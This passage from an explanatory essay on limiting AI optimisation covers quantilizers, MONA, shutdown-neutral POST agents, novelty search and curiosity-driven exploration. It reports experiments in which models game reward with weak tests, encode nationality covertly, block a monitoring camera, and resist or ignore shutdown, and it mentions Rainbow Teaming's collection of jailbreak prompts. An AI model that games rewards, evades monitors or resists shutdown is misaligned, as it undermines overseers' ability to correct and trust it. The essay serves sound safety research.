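Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose one in a million of a person's investment plans would crash the market, and these plans are the most profitable. A maximiser would choose one every time. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would choose one with probability 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the optimal strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

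The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning has a similar purpose, but it sets no fixed cap on how much likelier an answer can become. In the earlier example of flattery, such training raised the share of flattering answers from 1% to 60%, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most 10%.

#### When the bound fails

The bound depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If one in a hundred of a person's plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose a disastrous plan every time. There may be no record of human behaviour for tasks nobody has done before. A model that imitates people may also be least accurate about the rare actions that matter most.

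*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer can be unsafe even if people do well on average. Suppose 99% of a person's plans each do one unit of good that the system's utility function omits, and the other 1% each do 99 units of harm that it also omits. The omitted effects average to zero. But if the harmful plans score highest on the utility function, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from those. Carey proves that the safety guarantee weakens as the possible omitted benefits grow, and disappears if they have no limit.

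Repeated choices also undermine the bound. Suppose a harmful plan takes three unusual actions in a row, and the quantilizer chooses afresh at each step. With q = 0.01, each action can become 100 times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely. A sequence that a person would carry out once in a million attempts could then become certain.

Choosing the whole plan at once restores the bound, but over 100 steps, a total factor of 100 lets the probability of each action rise by less than 5% on average, so the system could hardly depart from what a person would do at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions by assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, so it does not cover plans whose harm comes from the combination of decisions.

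Random choice by itself doesn't remove the incentive to gain power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules its power-seeking results cover. A quantilizer's protection has to come from a trusted distribution in which seizing power is rare.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the written reward differed from the real aim. In a pinball game, for example, the aim was a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward counted only the score. An ordinary reinforcement learner exploited the reward in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which learned to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than it on the real aim each time. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task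 where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey suggests that errors in learning the distribution may weaken the guarantee in practice.

A language model would also need help with the random choice. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models sample badly even from simple distributions. When asked to write a multiple-choice question, for instance, they strongly favour C as the correct answer. They are much better at converting random numbers they are given into the required distribution, so ordinary code could supply the numbers.

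### Short-horizon training

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making a system optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much, because it would weaken all of the system's planning. It is more favourable to training that rewards the system for looking only a limited distance ahead.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later gain.

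Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) credits it only with

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer who thinks each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training then gives the system no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

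In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they weren't thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.

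Another model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one case it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

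The third experiment used a simple simulated agent that was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. When training optimized for rewards far enough ahead, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double the reward. With MONA, it pushed in only one box if the overseer's estimates were accurate enough. When the estimates were very inaccurate, the agent needed a longer training horizon to complete the task.

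The approval must not depend on real outcomes, a restriction related to the Scientist AI's consequence invariance. When the researchers based approval of the rewritten loan applications on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the first model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the second model through tone, and the hack returned.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that detects each test and prints the expected answer. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the benefits don't yet outweigh the drawbacks.

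The method limits what training rewards, but the trained system may still have long-range goals. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet some plan a rhyme several words ahead. A model might also keep long-range goals from earlier training.

### Preferences between histories of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes leaving a system's goals largely alone but making it neutral about when it shuts down. The system should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a possible history of the system up to its shutdown. It may prefer making five paperclips to making four in the same length of time, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. These are preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that no improvement to either option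 would create a preference.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. A system prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In realistic situations, every action open to a POST agent leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. The agent therefore never faces a pure choice between trajectory lengths, so the definition doesn't imply that it would choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

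In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent, which has preferences only between same-length trajectories, compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

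The general argument needs one more assumption, that a competent agent won't pay to change the odds between things when it has no preference between them. Someone with no favourite ice cream flavour won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one at random. Since a POST agent has no preference between lengths, it won't pay to change the odds of early or late shutdown. Thornley calls this *neutrality*. With some further conditions, the agent maximises

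Σ u_l(X) instead of Σ P(l | X) · u_l(X),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of option X if the history has length l. The agent therefore behaves as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down, but it can still invest for the future.

#### Training experiments

To train such agents, researchers have them repeat a task many times with no memory of earlier attempts, and reduce the reward each time an agent chooses a history length it has chosen before. The best strategy is then to choose a length at random and do as well as possible within it.

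In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated agents that collected coins in a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, the agents chose fairly randomly how long to run before shutdown. They also collected 11–18% more of the coins available for the length they chose than ordinary agents did, perhaps because choosing randomly kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

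The researchers also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On test tasks, Qwen chose the longer history 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% afterwards. In a harder test, the models could delay shutdown in a way that raised their expected score overall but lowered it for each history length, as in the paperclip example.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
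| Qwen: average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average probability of influencing shutdown | 42% | 23% |

The models had seen no choices of this kind in training, so the result is evidence that the effect generalises. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, so a rate of 30% is still far from neutral. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length, so it may partly have learned to leave shutdown alone instead of learning neutrality.

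Larger models already comply with most shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a way to check that the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks, though Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of tests on one set. In most failures on the two sets based on standard benchmarks, the model carried on with the task.

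Neutrality may not prevent that kind of failure, because an agent may lose nothing by ignoring a request and continuing to work. In Cullen and colleagues' tests, the trained Qwen model was nearly indifferent to delaying shutdown when doing so had no downside. Thornley suggests also training agents to have an aversion to resisting shutdown, since even a weak one would give resistance a downside.

#### Objections

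*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that POST reduces performance too much. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent enough time to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it every time, but a POST agent presses it only half the time, even if doing so would let it collect a million coins. The usefulness score in the experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the length the agent chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference.

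Thornley's point that every length remains possible in real choices answers the button example, but not the broader objection. If the paperclips in the table were lives saved, the neutral agent would still allow shutdown and save 0.6 fewer lives on average, because it is designed to give up such gains.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it 1% likely, and an agent that avoids early shutdown earns another $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but stealing brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but not for irreversible ones.

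An agent might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown, for example by building a robot that will prevent its shutdown only if good news arrives. Late shutdown would then tend to coincide with good outcomes. In Thornley's example, this raises the agent's average earnings, given late shutdown, from $2.50 to $3.33, without lowering its earnings if shutdown comes early. Thornley expects such arrangements to take a lot of resources and be easy to spot, because a neutral agent won't spend extra resources to hide them.

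Researchers also dispute whether agents would keep these preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with preferential gaps will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that close the gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* denies that the gaps lead agents to choose strategies that are worse in every respect. Thornley also denied this in the example of the egg and the album. If that is right, agents don't need to close the gaps to avoid such strategies, though training for other tasks might still close them.

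### Comparison

The quantilizer's guarantee bounds harm itself, while MONA's theorem covers what training rewards, and Thornley's covers how an agent would behave if it already met certain conditions. For MONA and POST, only experiments can show whether training produces a system that behaves as intended.

| Design | What it limits | What it guarantees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | How good an outcome the system seeks | Nothing about how the system reaches its target | Gains above the target |
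| Quantilizer | How strongly the system favours high-scoring actions | For a single choice, expected harm at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution | Plans that people would almost never try |
| MONA | How far ahead training rewards the system for looking | No training incentive to set up later rewards | Good plans that the overseer can't recognise |
| POST | Which outcomes the system compares | An agent that meets the conditions never pays to delay shutdown | Gains from operating for longer, and caution about actions that lead to shutdown |

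## Evolutionary search without an objective

Satisficers, quantilizers and POST agents still have something to pursue. Another approach is to remove the target from the search that produces a system, which is easy to test with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, and fill the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best scorers. The scoring rule, called the *fitness function*, normally measures how close a candidate comes to what the programmer wants, but the programmer can replace it without changing the rest of the algorithm.

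In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) replaced the objective of an evolutionary search with a measure of novelty. They argue that rewarding progress towards an ambitious objective can stop a search from reaching it, and that ignoring the objective sometimes works better.

### Deceptive objectives

An objective is *deceptive* when improving the score on it leads the search away from the solution. For example, someone with a finger stuck in each end of a woven finger trap will naturally pull, which tightens the trap. To get out, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Under a deceptive objective, the intermediate results that a search would have to pass through, which Lehman and Stanley call *stepping stones*, score badly, so selection discards them.

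The main test is a maze. A simulated robot has a fixed time to drive from the start to the exit, and evolution has to find a neural network that steers it there. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest walls, and four more indicate the direction of the exit. The obvious fitness function is how close to the exit the robot ends up.

But the maze has dead ends close to the exit, separated from it by a wall. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end 10 units from the exit, while another gets halfway along the true route and stops 60 units away. Selection favours the first robot. Its descendants can reach the exit only by turning away from the dead end and moving further from the exit at first, and each small change that leaves them further away lowers their score.

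Measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would solve this particular problem, because the robot on the true route would then score better. But the programmer would need to know the route, and Lehman and Stanley's argument is about problems where nobody knows the route to a solution.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found. The programmer first decides how to describe behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is just the place where it stops. The score of a candidate x is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

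ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), for i = 1 to k,

where μ_i is the i-th nearest behaviour. The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive* of earlier behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. A candidate that scores above a set threshold joins the archive. The highest scorers become parents of the next generation.

Suppose behaviour is a single number, the archive contains 1, 2 and 10, and k is 2. For simplicity, this example leaves out the rest of the population.

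| Candidate | Distances to 1, 2 and 10 | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10, 9, 1 | 1 and 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 7 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

Both candidates are one unit from their nearest neighbour, so they would tie if k were 1. With k = 2, the candidate at 11 wins because the search has hardly visited that region.

The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already been. The program does not use the exit to choose parents, and checks whether a robot has reached it only to determine when to stop.

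Lehman and Stanley combined this score with an existing algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Simple behaviours therefore tend to come first. Once robots have crashed into the nearby walls in every easy way, a robot can stop somewhere new only by avoiding those walls, so selecting for novelty can produce skill.

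### The maze and walking experiments

The researchers ran NEAT 40 times on each of two mazes with each of three scores: nearness to the exit, novelty, and a random number. Each run tested at most 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Score | Runs that solved the maze | Average robots tested before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Nearness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
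| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Nearness to the exit | 3 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding nearness to the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search worked better than both, which shows that it does more than search blindly.

The walking experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to travel as far as possible. An objective based on distance favours robots that fall a long way forward, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search instead recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass every second and rewarded unfamiliar patterns, including new ways of falling over. Over 50 runs with each method, its best robots travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the objective-based search. The best single robot from novelty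 search travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the objective-based search.

Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its walking robots had an average of 88 connections, against 273 for those evolved for distance.

### Where novelty search struggles

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference. A robot could now end up somewhere new just by driving in a slightly different direction across the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search had done well in the closed maze partly because the walls limited robots to a few places, including the exit.

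The method also depends on how a person chooses to define behaviour. The 2008 paper that introduced it, Lehman and Stanley's *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, acknowledged that the measure of behaviour must fit the problem, just as a fitness function must. According to *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, the method is feasible only with a task-specific description of behaviour. In the maze, describing behaviour by location builds in the information that location matters, which is useful when the aim is to reach a particular place.

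Further runs in the hard maze show how much the choice of behaviour description matters. Recording each robot's position 200 times (400 numbers in total) made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into 16 squares, and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. This description treats a robot in a dead end as identical to one at the same distance on the correct route, so the search may discard a stepping stone because it does not count as new.

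Evidence on whether novelty search prepares a population for new problems is mixed. In *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, Shorten and Nitschke (2014) evolved robots on fairly easy mazes, using either novelty or an objective, and then moved the populations to harder mazes. The populations evolved through novelty search adapted less well. In *Evolving Generalised Maze Solvers* (2015), they looked for single controllers that could solve a broad range of mazes, and the results favoured novelty search and hybrids of the two methods. These findings can both be right, because a population's ability to adapt quickly to a new maze is different from a single robot's ability to solve many. The easy mazes may also have had few deceptive dead ends, which would have made the objective a good guide.

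### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where people bred images. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received 15 new variations. Users could publish their results and continue from images that others had published. The site as a whole had no target, but its users found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and a car.

Each Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network, evolved with NEAT, that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its brightness and colour. The skull's ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People chose these images because they liked them, not because they were trying to produce a skull.

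In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) turned six of these images into objectives. They used the same software and kind of network, but replaced the users with a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target image, point by point. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

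| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 | – |
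| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 | – |

A failed run for the skull tested 4.5 million images. The original skull's line of descent passed through 74 generations of 15 images each, or 1,110 in total, not counting the other branches that users explored.

Woolley and Stanley blame deception. The early ancestors of the eye image look nothing like an eye, so a fitness function that rewards resemblance removes them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would remove them even more reliably. The search instead improves the picture one patch at a time, adding some network structure for each patch, which is why even the successful runs produced bloated networks. Some of the bloat may come from time, though, since NEAT adds structure as it runs and these runs lasted much longer than the originals.

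The fitness function could guide evolution when the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern. With only the strengths of the network's five connections left to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers chose the skull after users had found it. The experiment therefore compares the chance of finding one particular image with the chance of finding any of a huge number of interesting ones. Nobody has shown that a search without an objective would find the same skull twice, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find the skull virtually impossible to breed again from scratch. They reply that we should judge an evolutionary algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things, as nature does, and not by whether it can repeat one of them. That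 standard is sensible for a website of pictures, but less so for engineering problems that require a particular result.

Other methods can also reach these targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding diversity as well as resemblance to the target helps, and that ordinary neural network training works well if the network's structure is fixed in advance. The failure is therefore specific to one combination of algorithm and objective, and does not show that setting an objective always prevents a search from reaching it.

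### The same image from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that how the search found the skull matters even if ordinary training can reproduce it, because the two methods produce networks that are very different inside.

They rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then made a copy with random connection strengths and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts the connections step by step to reduce the error, until its output looked identical to the original's. Each neuron in such a network has an activity level at every point of the image, so the neuron's whole behaviour can be drawn as a picture.

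In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first organisation a *unified factored representation*, because it stores each regularity once and keeps different features separate. They call the second a *fractured entangled representation*.

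Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained copy produces meaningless distortions. The researchers picked examples that showed each network at its best, and published the full set. They found the same contrast for two other images, including a butterfly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that the trained butterfly network's internal patterns are asymmetric and ignore the butterfly's main structures.

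This matters for creativity because a network that represents symmetry once can be altered to give new symmetrical faces, while one that has fitted each half separately can reproduce only the face it was trained on. But it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from having no objective, because the Picbreeder network also grew from a tiny one and people chose its ancestors. They saw 15 variations at a time, so a network whose variations stayed coherent gave them more good images to choose from. Picbreeder may therefore have selected for such networks, which training to fit one fixed image does not do.

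Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than conventional training, and they leave open whether using gradient descent to seek novelty would produce tidier networks. There is no established method for doing this, so the experiment that would separate these explanations has not yet been done.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-3 is very old and, as they acknowledge, signs of the problem become harder to find as models grow.

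### Has the goal gone?

Novelty search still has an objective, since Lehman and Stanley write that their algorithm "explicitly maximizes novelty", but it has no fixed target. A behaviour that scores well at first scores badly once the archive contains several like it, so the search keeps moving to new behaviours. Although every round of selection favours a high score, novelty search probably doesn't meet Flint's definition of an optimising system, because it spreads out instead of settling into a small set of target states.

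Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, doubts that novelty search is an alternative to goal-directed methods. When the task is finding a path, he argues, novelty search is essentially a variant of a classic planning algorithm called a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). An RRT grows branching paths from the starting point by repeatedly picking a random location and extending the nearest branch a little way towards it. Most of the random locations fall in large unexplored areas, so the branches tend to grow into these areas until one reaches the destination.

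Both methods spread through the available space and stop when they reach the destination. But an RRT finds a path, while Lehman and Stanley's algorithm finds a neural network that can drive a robot along one using only its sensors. The comparison also supports part of Lehman and Stanley's case, because engineers find a basic RRT useful for reaching a destination even though it doesn't use the destination to decide where to grow. The goal is held by the person who set the problem and decided when the search should stop.

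Hertzmann's other objection concerns human creativity. Stanley and Lehman have cited Elvis Presley's sound, which came from playing around in the studio, as an example of discovery without an objective. Hertzmann replies that Presley and his band had the objective of recording a good song. Similarly, the Beatles' "Get Back" began with Paul McCartney improvising on a guitar, but the band was under great pressure to produce an album. On this view, creative people have goals too vague to determine the result, and they work out the details as they go.

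Both sides can agree that a detailed target is often a bad guide, because the goal of making a good song doesn't help you choose which half-finished tune to keep. They disagree about whether discovery can do without any standard at all, and the evidence from Picbreeder supports Hertzmann's view that it can't. Picbreeder's users had no common target, but they used their own taste to select images in every generation. Most of the images that such networks can produce are shapeless blobs, so someone has to recognise the rare ones worth keeping.

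Woolley and Stanley (2013) later measured how much human judgement can add to novelty search in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. They let a person watch maze robots, select those with promising behaviour, and request novel descendants. This method needed a quarter to a third as many evaluations as pure novelty search and took an eighth to a tenth of the time, including the time the person spent choosing. Woolley and Stanley present this as a search without an explicit objective, but a person watching robots in a maze probably has the exit in mind, so the result may show the value of an unstated goal.

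Such a search can still produce goal-directed systems, as the earlier example of mice bred for unusual behaviour suggested. The successful robots typically drove straight through the maze whether they had evolved for novelty or for nearness to the exit, so a behavioural score such as MEG could be equally high for robots from either search. To apply the causal test, an experimenter would have to move the exit and see whether the robots, or the search that made them, adjusted. A robot that follows its compass to the exit might pass, while one that only repeats a fixed sequence of turns would fail.

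### Combining novelty with quality

Once novelty search finds a solution, it does not select for improvements to it, because a small improvement, such as a slightly faster walk, is hardly new. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and an ordinary objective to refine them, or rewarding novelty and progress toward the objective at the same time. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones. Another option is to reward novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard, much as any way of life can persist in nature if it allows an organism to reproduce.

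*Quality-diversity* methods develop this idea. A common version divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. For example, a programmer could divide the maze into squares and keep the robot that reaches each square fastest. The search keeps the first robot to reach a square, however slow, until a faster one reaches it. Robots in dead ends can't displace robots on the true route, because they occupy different squares.

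A candidate from one cell can also have descendants that do well in another, which allows lucky changes of direction like the one Picbreeder's users made when an egg began to look like a teapot. These methods bring back an objective, but only to compare similar candidates. Someone still has to choose the cells and the measure of quality.

### Language models in the loop

Language models can take over some of these choices. They can produce sensible variations of a text and judge the results, whereas random changes to the text's letters would mostly produce nonsense. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two quality-diversity methods that use language models. QDAIF builds a varied collection of creative writing. Rainbow Teaming collects different prompts that make a target model misbehave, using a second model to judge whether a new prompt is better than the one already in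 its cell. It also filters out prompts too similar to their parents.

Measuring novelty still requires deciding what counts as different. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), which studied 15 language models as part of an evolutionary search, defined novelty as the distance to the nearest earlier solution, equivalent to k = 1 in a k-nearest-neighbor measure. The way of measuring distance depended on the task. For routes between cities, the study compared which cities each route linked directly, and for formulas, it compared the outputs over a fixed set of inputs.

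Earle and colleagues tested whether a model could also choose images by taste. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. The model chose parents for 20 generations at a time, then published an image for others to build on. Its instructions included no target. The researchers ran the experiment six times, producing 2,000 images each time.

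Each collection received scores for how well it covered a list of 1,824 common objects and how varied its images and captions were. Higher scores are better.

| Who chose the images | Common objects | Variety of images | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with 25% of choices made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
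| The model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model on its own found more recognisable objects than random choice did, but hardly more variety. It repeatedly chose the same kinds of object, and some collections contained dozens of near-identical foxes or fishbones. People moved between less similar objects. One of their lines of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

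Random choices added variety but made the images less sharp. Giving the model a different personality in each session worked better, but with only ten personalities, each tended to produce its own narrow range of images. One personality, instructed to look for the colour of terracotta, filled its part of the collection with almost identical reddish squares.

With 1,000 personalities, the captions became slightly more varied than those for the human collection. But between 10% and 20% of the images were now noisy, mostly grey patterns, which the captioning model described in many different ways. Like the robots that drove out of the open maze, these images scored highly for novelty but were of little interest. A newer model than Gemini 2.5 Pro might judge images better, though Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the same test because it concentrated even more on refining the images it favoured.

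## Exploration without external reward

Novelty search removes the fixed target from a process that breeds many systems. A similar experiment in reinforcement learning removes a single learner's external reward, which depends on success at a task. The learner then has to explore either at random or for a reason other than that reward.

### The combination lock

A standard example of a hard exploration problem works like a combination lock. Suppose the lock has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and any wrong action returns the learner to the start. If the learner is rewarded only when the lock opens, the reward gives it no guidance before its first success.

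Take a learner that chooses at random, and let E_k be the average number of actions it needs to complete k steps. It first has to complete k − 1 steps and then act once more. Half the time that action is wrong, and it has to begin again. So

E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + ½ · E_k, which gives E_k = 2 · E_(k−1) + 2.

Since E_0 = 0, the first values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general E_k = 2^(k+1) − 2. For 20 steps, this is 2^21 − 2 = 2,097,150 actions. The problem is the same as tossing a coin until it lands heads 20 times in a row, and the formula in Cut the Knot's *Waiting for Multiple Heads* gives the same answer.

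A learner that remembers what it has tried needs far fewer. At worst, it picks the wrong action first at every step. At step k, the mistake costs one action, and getting back costs another k − 1, because the learner has to repeat the correct actions it already knows. It then takes the remaining action, which must be right. The most it can need is therefore

20 correct actions + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 20 + 210 = 230.

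With 40 steps, the remembering learner needs at most 860 actions, and the random one needs about 2.2 trillion on average.

Neither learner uses a reward. The second is faster because it always heads for the last choice it hasn't fully tried, and picks its actions to get there. If someone pushed it back to the start, it would return to the same place. Exploring this lock efficiently requires aiming at places not yet tried, but such an aim is short-lived and much weaker than a long-range goal.

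*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls exploration *undirected* if it picks actions at random and *directed* if it uses what the learner has found out so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version of the lock to show that a learner that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess every step correctly in one attempt, so its losses grow exponentially with the length of the lock. Losses grow only polynomially with *optimism*, which means treating poorly known actions as if they might turn out very well.

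The combination lock is hard because mistakes undo progress. If a wrong action left the learner where it was, choosing at random would open the lock in 40 actions on average. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) looks for conditions where random exploration is good enough, and gives the lock as a case where it isn't. A learner that usually chooses whatever has earned the most reward so far, and occasionally acts at random, probably does even worse on the lock than one that always acts at random.

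### Curiosity as a reward

Many researchers have replaced or supplemented the external reward with an *intrinsic reward*, which the learner computes from its own experience. In a common version of curiosity, the learner trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the model's error:

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action).

The reward is 0.11 if the mouse's model assigned a 90% probability to what the mouse then sees, and 4.6 if it assigned 1%. As the model improves, familiar places yield less and less reward, so the mouse moves on.

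In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They had the model predict a summary of the next screen instead of every pixel to keep prediction manageable. They hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive.

The curious agents still collected more points than random players in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers summarised the screen. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball in play so long that the game's emulator broke.

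An agent needs little skill to beat random play, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises the score because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, part of the agents' guidance came from the designers' goals, much as Picbreeder's search relied on its users' taste.

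The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody had rewarded survival. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so dying earned them little curiosity reward. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, and it shows that removing the external reward does not remove the pressure towards self-preservation.

#### Unpredictable noise

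Prediction error has a serious weakness as a reward, because some things stay unpredictable however well the agent understands them. Suppose a television switches to one of 100 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of only 1%, so the agent receives the same reward of −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6 for every press, no matter how many times it has pressed the button.

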